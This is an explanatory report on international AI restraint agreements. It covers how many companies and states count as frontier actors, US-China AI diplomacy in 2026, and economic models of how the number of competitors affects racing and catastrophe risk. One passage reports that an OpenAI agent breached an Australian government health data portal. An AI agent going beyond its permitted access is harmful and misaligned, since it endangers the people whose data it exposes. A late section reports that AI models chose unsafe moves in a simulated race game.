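# The number of frontier AI actors, non-signatories and free riding on AI restraint

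## What a restraint agreement is and who can stand outside it

In an AI restraint agreement, companies or states agree to develop the most capable AI models more slowly than they could. They might pause, training nothing stronger than the best models they already have. They might instead cap the computation used in any one training run, or wait longer between generations of models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a worldwide slowdown, and several of his rivals endorsed the idea. Such an agreement binds only those who join it. How much that matters depends on how many others could build such models, and on what they would do while the members hold back.

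The frontier is the capability level of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a frontier model is one at that level. Reaching it takes compute, meaning the chips used to train and run models and the calculations they perform. During training, software feeds a model vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. Once training ends, the weights are ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. This matters for an agreement because inspectors can count chips, but weights can cross a border on a hard drive. An outsider can therefore reach the frontier by training its own model or by getting hold of someone else's.

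Restraint is different from safety testing and export controls, though governments often discuss them together. A company can test every model thoroughly and still build the next one as fast as its chips allow. Export controls, such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, slow somebody else down. A party that practises restraint gives something up itself: a company forgoes sales, and a state does without tools its army or intelligence services want. These losses are the main reason participants care who stays outside an agreement.

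### Company pledges, national rules and agreements between states

A single company can hold back on its own. Amodei said at the UN General Assembly in September that Anthropic would slow its development, according to Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. Such a pledge is attractive because it needs no one else's consent, but outsiders can't enforce it and the company's rivals carry on. Reddy points out that a firm that delays a product or withholds a powerful capability may give its competitors an advantage, at a time when these firms are competing for users and valuations and some are preparing to go public.

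A national rule solves the domestic half of that problem. If the law holds every American developer to the same limit, none of them loses ground to another, and the government can enforce the limit with courts and fines. Foreign developers are still free to go further. An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories "a unilateral handicap". Reddy in The Indian Express sees the same trap at two levels, since companies hesitate because of other companies and countries because of other countries.

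An agreement between states can deal with the foreign half of the problem, at least among the states that sign. No court or police force can enforce it, so each government has to satisfy itself that the others are keeping their word. It also depends on national rules, because companies train most frontier models and governments have to pass the obligation on to them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made this point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* about a much more modest scheme, under which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of AI accidents. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require their own companies to report such accidents. A cap on training would need domestic rules at least as extensive.

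Each step up turns some outsiders into insiders. When Anthropic slows down alone, every other developer is outside. An American law would also bind OpenAI, Google and Meta, whether or not they agreed, leaving only foreign developers outside. A treaty between the United States and China would add the Chinese developers, leaving only third countries and any company that managed to operate beyond the reach of both governments. Each step is also harder to take, since a pledge needs a decision by one company's leadership, while a treaty needs agreement between two governments that see each other as rivals.

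### Free riders, competitors and bystanders

Those who accept an agreement are its signatories, and everyone else is a non-signatory. Non-signatories differ a good deal in how much harm they can do, depending on whether they could reach the frontier while the agreement lasts and, if so, whether they intend to.

A free rider benefits from the restraint of others without restraining itself. Suppose that the United States and China pause, and that a third country with able developers, some distance behind, declines to join. Its companies keep working at their usual pace, yet its hospitals and banks are safer than before, because accidents with the strongest models can do harm outside the country that built them. In 2026, for example, VOA reported that Australia said an OpenAI agent (a program that takes actions on computer systems by itself) had breached a government health data portal. Even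 without overtaking the members, the free rider damages the agreement, because each member can see that it might have had the same protection without pausing. An agreement can survive one such outsider, but it will collapse if enough members leave for the same reason.

One kind of outsider is a competitor that uses the pause to get ahead. The standard example is an American slowdown that China does not join, and President Trump gave this as his reason for rejecting the idea. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that on 14 September he described efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Such an outsider defeats the purpose of the agreement, because the dangerous model still gets built, a non-member owns it, and the members have given up the lead that might have let them respond.

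China may be close enough to play that part. The Brussels Times article reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, fell from about 70% to nearer 30% in the year to September 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the traffic follows price. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.14 per million units of input text for its V4 Flash model, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the same article says American laboratories still dominate the expensive end of the market. The judgement of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, may be a better guide. VOA quotes him as thinking that the United States is ahead but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may be enough to make an agreement unstable, since it determines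 whether an outsider thinks it is worth trying to catch up.

A bystander cannot reach the frontier within the life of the agreement. A clear example is a small state with no AI developers and no large data centres. The Brussels Times piece puts Europe in roughly this position, as a large economy a long way behind in both compute and frontier models, though the label is much more open to dispute for Europe. Like a free rider, a bystander benefits from lower risk without giving anything up. But it has no frontier development to give up, so whether it signs makes no difference to the restraint.

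Competitors are therefore the greatest threat to an agreement, free riders are some threat if they are numerous, and bystanders are little threat. Bystanders can still matter, though, because a country that could never build a frontier model may have chips on its soil that others can rent. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains. Members of a pause would have the same reason to care about those data centres.

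These labels can also change with the length of the pause. An outsider's catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level at which the members have stopped. If its catch-up time is eighteen months and the pause lasts two years, it has six months left in which it can move ahead. An outsider with a catch-up time of five years is a bystander to that pause, but becomes a possible competitor if the members extend the pause to six years. An outsider's intentions are harder to judge than how far behind it is. A capable developer that has not signed and keeps training looks much the same from outside whether it is content to stay somewhat behind or is waiting for a chance to move ahead, and cautious members will tend to assume the latter.

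### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between governments limits how capable a frontier model may be or how fast anyone may build one. The United States has no such domestic limit either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was still urging her colleagues to "pause advanced AI development". The voluntary White House Accord concerns internal controls and outside auditors, and officials and companies set dates for it on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The European Union's AI Act provides for model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, but a developer can meet such duties while building at full speed.

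The United States and China do have a dialogue on AI, which Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it. They held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, then produced two commitments on AI. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and they will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which nearly match. The White House text has "super intelligence"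 where the Chinese one has "AI", because Trump prefers that name.

The channel is still mostly undefined. The White House announcement gave no start date and specified neither the incidents that would justify using the channel nor the information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that it would deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it requires very little of either government. A government that reports an accident gives up some secrecy but no models, so the channel's success would be weak evidence that the two could keep to an agreement that required them to give up more.

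Beijing's public response to the idea of an actual slowdown was hostile. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that pacing the frontier worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on selling China the best chips and the machines that make them. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered a question about the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Korea Times quotes the state-run Global Times, which described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China's minister of state security complained in a journal article that weekend that some countries invoke national security to keep others away from advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying the Washington Post.

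Most of this is an objection to the terms. Under Amodei's proposal, China would slow down while the measures that hold it back stayed in place. The Brussels Times article adds that a ceiling agreed now would preserve the American lead just as China's cheaper and faster-growing electricity supply began to make a difference. Beijing might think differently about a bargain that relaxed the chip controls, but there is no sign that it has offered one. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI "always under human control", but did not agree to slow it.

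In September, before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. So each government declined restraint, and each saw the other as the competitor that would gain if it held back.

The United States and China softened their language in November but took on no obligations. Bessent told an American audience that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.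 The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. This was a real change of tone from two months earlier, when he had called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The administration has also declared its opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported a few days later, which leaves little room for a treaty that caps development.

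The presidents' meeting was also separate from the dialogue session that Bessent and He were due to hold before the end of November, and it is unclear from reports of the Shenzhen talks whether that session took place. Even regular sessions would need institutions to support them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless each side has agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". Trump and Xi's next chance to say more is likely to be the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

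## Who counts as a frontier actor and how many there are

There are at least three reasonable tests for who counts as a frontier actor. Under a capability test, an actor counts if its best model is within a stated number of months of the best in the world. Under a compute test, it counts if it controls enough chips to train such a model, even if it has never tried. Under an entry test, it counts if it could acquire both the chips and the model before the agreement ends. Depending on the test, between two and about sixteen companies are frontier actors. The number of states varies much less, and most versions of the tests give two, the United States and China.

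### Distance from the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap equals roughly six months of progress at the frontier. The table uses this rate to estimate how many months each company's best-scoring model was behind Claude Fable 5, the leader in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

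| Company | Best-scoring model (2026) | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | under 1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6, August | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, August | 155.2 | 6 |
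| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 155.2 | 6 |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2, June | 152.0 | 9 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5, April | 142.5 | 17 |

With a cut-off of three months, only Anthropic and OpenAI count. A six-month cut-off adds Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and two more weeks would add DeepSeek and Meta. A twelve-month cut-off brings the total to ten by adding Zhipu and Thinking Machines, an American start-up whose best model scores 150.2. Four of the ten are Chinese, which is probably an undercount, because Epoch's table has no entry for ByteDance or Tencent. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, names both among the technology giants building Chinese AI.

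The order in the middle of the table means little. Epoch's 90% confidence range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which covers the scores of all the companies from Google down to Meta and overlaps slightly with the range for Claude Fable 5. Google's score comes from its Flash line, traditionally made up of smaller, cheaper models, so the company may well be able to build something stronger than it has released.

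A company can keep its best model out of such a table. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, explains that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the model does not appear in Epoch's data. This doesn't change the count, because Anthropic qualifies at any cut-off. But the capability test would miss a developer that released nothing, and inspectors would have to look for its chips instead.

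### How far behind China is

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September essay, in which he treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down on their own.

Epoch AI has made the most careful measurement of how far Chinese models trail American ones, using model data up to December 2025. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

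Applying the same method to the September data puts Kimi K3 about four and a half months behind on the day Moonshot released it. By 1 September the gap had grown to six months, because no Chinese developer had released anything better. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and then drops at the next release, so a single reading can overstate or understate it.

Measuring a model's lag behind the frontier is also complicated because models rarely have matching scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag. The first measures it from the nearest frontier model above the laggard's score, which understates it. The second uses the nearest one below, which overstates it, and the third compares trend lines. For Kimi K3 on its release day, these methods give roughly 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months. The differences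 are small, but if an agreement set its cut-off at five months, the choice of method would determine which side of it Kimi K3 fell on.

Larger errors come from what the tests measure. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index declared the performance gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). That figure is based on Arena scores, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Arena users vote between two models' answers, and people asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that shows up on hard ones. In July Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the part of a program that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

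Two government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much wider gap in hacking, one of the abilities most likely to motivate a pause. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The testers call the results preliminary, and Kimi K3 did complete the network attack in one of its ten attempts. Even so, a general index can make a country look closer to the frontier than it is in the abilities that worry governments most.

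Release timing also points to a longer Chinese lag. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that American companies often hold their strongest models for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the usual estimate, which would make the lag eight or nine months.

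Some estimates of how far DeepSeek trails the US frontier may be too high. In an April test, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports, and CAISI's results showed the gap widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and it suspected CAISI of having a political agenda.

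In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a gap of up to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the ratings firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But the firm had recently changed its methodology, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

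Six to nine months is therefore a fair range for China's lag in late 2026. On any of these estimates, China counts as a frontier actor if the capability test allows a twelve-month lag, except perhaps in hacking, but it may not if the test allows only six months.

### Enough chips to train a frontier model

The compute test needs a threshold. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, though it warns that the figure is speculative. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training if it runs at 40% of its maximum speed. A company would need about 145,000 H100s to do that many calculations in 100 days.

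Five American companies easily have enough compute to count as frontier actors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory just under a million and xAI 615,000. The ranges around these estimates are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from about 1 million to 2.5 million. A developer needs far more compute than its final training run requires, because it also has to run experiments and serve customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers.

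ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have roughly sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If that ratio holds for the five companies above, which used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, all the Chinese laboratories together had around 380,000. This figure is rough because the two estimates may cover different companies and dates, but it suggests that one Chinese company would need well over a third of that total to repeat the Grok 4 run. Few if any Chinese companies could do this alone, though the Chinese state could by pooling the country's chips.

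Several Chinese companies could probably meet a lower threshold set at GPT-5's training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, about an eighth of Grok 4's total, though both estimates are speculative. GPT-5 still scored higher than Grok 4. Training it would take about 19,000 H100s running for 100 days. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, and it scored within five points of GPT-5. Any fixed threshold will let in more companies as training methods improve.

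An agreement would need to cover both the developers that train the models and the cloud providers that decide who gets the chips. A test based on chip ownership would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, because they own very few of the chips they use. Some of the cloud providers they rent from would be left out if the test were based on use instead. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have no model near the frontier, but when a lease ends they can use the chips for their own training or rent them to someone else.

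### Who could arrive during an agreement

xAI is the best evidence of how fast a new company can arrive. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. By its own account, it took 122 days in 2024 to build Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, and another 92 days to double the number of chips. In Epoch's index, its Grok-2 scored 130.8 in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 led with 142.7. Seven months later Grok 4 scored 146.9, within a point of the leader. The company had gone from nothing to the frontier in two years and four months.

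xAI has since fallen about five months behind despite its chips, and SpaceX, which now runs its data centres, rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Reaching the frontier was evidently easier for xAI than staying there, but during a pause the frontier would not advance, so an entrant would need to reach it only once. An outsider facing export controls would probably take longer than xAI did, because xAI had unrestricted access to American chips and engineers.

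*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a non-signatory that was well behind when an agreement began and then obtains enough chips for the largest training run the agreement permits. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve. With 100 days for training, the non-signatory would need between seven and fifteen months, plus any time for research or failed attempts. A one-year pause would therefore keep out most newcomers that still had to build a data centre, but a two-year pause would not.

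The months in the table are also a poor guide to how long a developer would need to catch up, because they reflect how fast the leaders improved. Mistral is 17 months behind on that measure, but its best score has risen by only about ten points a year since February 2024. At that rate it would need two years to reach Claude Fable 5's level. Moonshot gained almost 17 points in the year to July 2026 and would need about four months at that pace.

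Moonshot would probably slow down once the leaders stopped, because it would have no newer American models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models, about twice the present lag.

The next table gives the results. The last row assumes a two-year agreement. It involves more judgement than the other rows because it depends on which companies could assemble a research team as well as obtain chips.

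| Test | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Best model within 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI | United States |
| Best model within 12 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Thinking Machines, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | United States, China |
| Chips for a run the size of Grok 4's | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as users; Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as owners | United States, China |
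| Chips and model within two years | The ten companies within 12 months, plus Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax; Mistral is a borderline case | United States, China; France is a borderline case, and a few others might qualify if they could buy the chips |

Other evidence supports the short list of states. Poleg calculates in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls on China and has an interest in describing a two-country contest, but Epoch's scores are consistent with its claim.

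Google DeepMind complicates the count of states because it is based in London but has an American parent. Epoch's dataset lists its models under both countries, which would make the United Kingdom a third frontier state, about five months behind. For a restraint agreement, it makes more sense to ask which government could stop the training. The US government could do so through the parent company, whether or not Britain had signed. Britain could obstruct work in London, but it could not easily carry on if Google withdrew its models and chips. It would become a frontier state in its own right only if it had a developer and a supply of compute that no foreign government could cut off.

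## How the number of competitors changes the incentive to race

It matters whether two companies or sixteen count as frontier actors, because each chooses its pace partly by watching the others. A developer alone at the frontier could spend an extra year on safety work and lose little except time. With rivals close behind, it could lose the lead by taking that year. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of this pressure. Most imply that more competitors make a race more dangerous. At least one implies the opposite, largely because of a different assumption about when a company suffers from its own carelessness.

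### Armstrong's model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

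The number µ sets how much a team's ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 5, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is five times the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is well below 1, a weak team can beat a strong one just by taking fewer precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Many firms probably fall between the two. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage.

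In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But if it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. Since it wins with probability 1/n, its expected loss from the added risk is ε/n.

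When µ is below en, the gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 90% for ten. For comparison, two companies are within three months of the best model, and ten are within twelve months. The third team adds 17 percentage points to the risk and the tenth adds about one, so in this model a new team raises the risk most when there are few competitors.

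Adding teams raises the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, but it gains just as much from skimping on safety. In the formula, the risk depends only on the teams' enmity (e) multiplied by their number (n), so halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount.

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then take risks to catch up, while strong ones can be careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (full safety). With more teams, the winner is more likely to be strong, and when µ is large this outweighs the added pressure to cut safety. The risk is then (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), which falls quickly as n grows. The table gives the risk from the model's formulas at e = 0.5.

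| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two only when ability counts for a lot and teams keep it secret. At this level of enmity, µ has to be above about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5% with either two teams or five. So extra competitors help only in a race that is already fairly safe. Frontier developers know a good deal about each other, because they release most of their models and anyone can test them. Their situation is probably closest to the bottom row, where five teams are worse than two whether µ is 1 or 5, although companies do hold some models back.

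### A model in which two is the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, a lone developer is fairly safe, the danger is greatest with two competitors, and each additional competitor reduces it.

Each player in his model decides how much to restrain its technology. Beyond some unknown limit, the technology becomes catastrophic for everybody, so the overall risk depends on the least restrained player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and less restraint gives a better chance of winning it. No player wants to be more cautious than the rest, since that would lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer. They therefore all settle on the same level of restraint.

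Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises linearly as restraint falls. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, N the number of players, π the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α the degree to which the contest favours the least restrained player. In the safest equilibrium, p/(1 − p) = (N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N). With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk falls from about 42% for two players to 32% for five and 21% for ten. The two-player risk is this high even though the players fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they value winning.

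In Polborn's model, a player's carelessness endangers that player whether or not they win, because a catastrophe kills the losers too. Extra rivals leave that danger almost unchanged, whereas in Armstrong's model they reduce it. Extra rivals also reduce the gain from carelessness, since a small step ahead is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

This assumption seems more realistic for frontier AI in one way, because a company could lose control of a model during testing and do great harm without ever having the best product. But Polborn also assumes that everyone faces the same unknown limit, so a newcomer that is at least as restrained as the others adds no danger of its own. Real companies use different methods and have different weaknesses, so each additional company is another chance for something to go wrong.

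He also holds the eagerness of the keenest player fixed as the number of players grows. This assumption is important because, in his model, the keenest player alone determines how much restraint the others can keep up. If a third player joins the two in the example and values winning twice as much as they do, the risk rises from 42% to 56% by his formula. If α is large enough, everyone abandons restraint, however many players there are.

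A newer model, which Polborn also co-wrote, supports the usual view. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

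They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

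Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the same threshold and raises the risk when the number is above it. Limits on resources such as chips could therefore slow a small field down but make it less safe. Dziuda favours policies that reduce the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

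### Estimates for two, three and four labs

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of each extra competitor in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, while its share for safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. The earlier a lab finishes, the better its chance of winning the prize.

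Delay makes the period safer in this model because researchers have longer to learn about safety before each stronger model arrives. But delay costs a lab money and perhaps the prize, so it accepts another month only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the minimum the racing hurdle, and it equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), and κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). The first term grows with N because each lab counts only 1/N of the industry's danger but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. The second grows because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from.

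With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which makes the hurdle 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another.

| Number of labs | Racing hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
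|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The figures for two and four labs show how the risk would change from that assumed starting point. A fifth lab makes no difference because four labs already spend all the compute the model allows. If the risk with three racing labs is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

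The result also depends on how danger grows with the number of labs. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same for two labs as for four, so each extra lab reduces every lab's share. Gan also tries a version in which each lab carries its own fixed amount of danger. That version's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each lab's incentive to race peaks at three. Total risk still rises with every added lab up to five, the largest number he tries, because a catastrophe could start at any of them.

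This second version is probably closer to the position of a newcomer during a pause. Even if no member sped up in response, the newcomer would add its own risk of an accident.

### Races between simulated players

Researchers use simulated races to study this question because the real AI race can't be rerun with different numbers of companies. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of players who copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race between two players, with unsafe play 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off playing safe once the risk of a setback passes 33%, but the players learn to do so only when it passes 78%.

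In a short race with more than two teams, this middle zone grows until players don't become safe by themselves at any level of risk. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player, who then wins. If each company had an independent 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one did so would be 19% with two companies and 41% with five.

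In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a similar game in groups of three, four and five. In each round, every player chose a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe one, worth 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything if it had made unsafe moves. For a leader that had made only unsafe moves, the chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races and made 6,120 decisions in total.

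| Number of players | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Both models were most reckless in groups of four, but the number of players mattered much less than which model was playing. Pham and colleagues don't treat the pattern as an effect of group size, because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the study had no matching set of two-player races.

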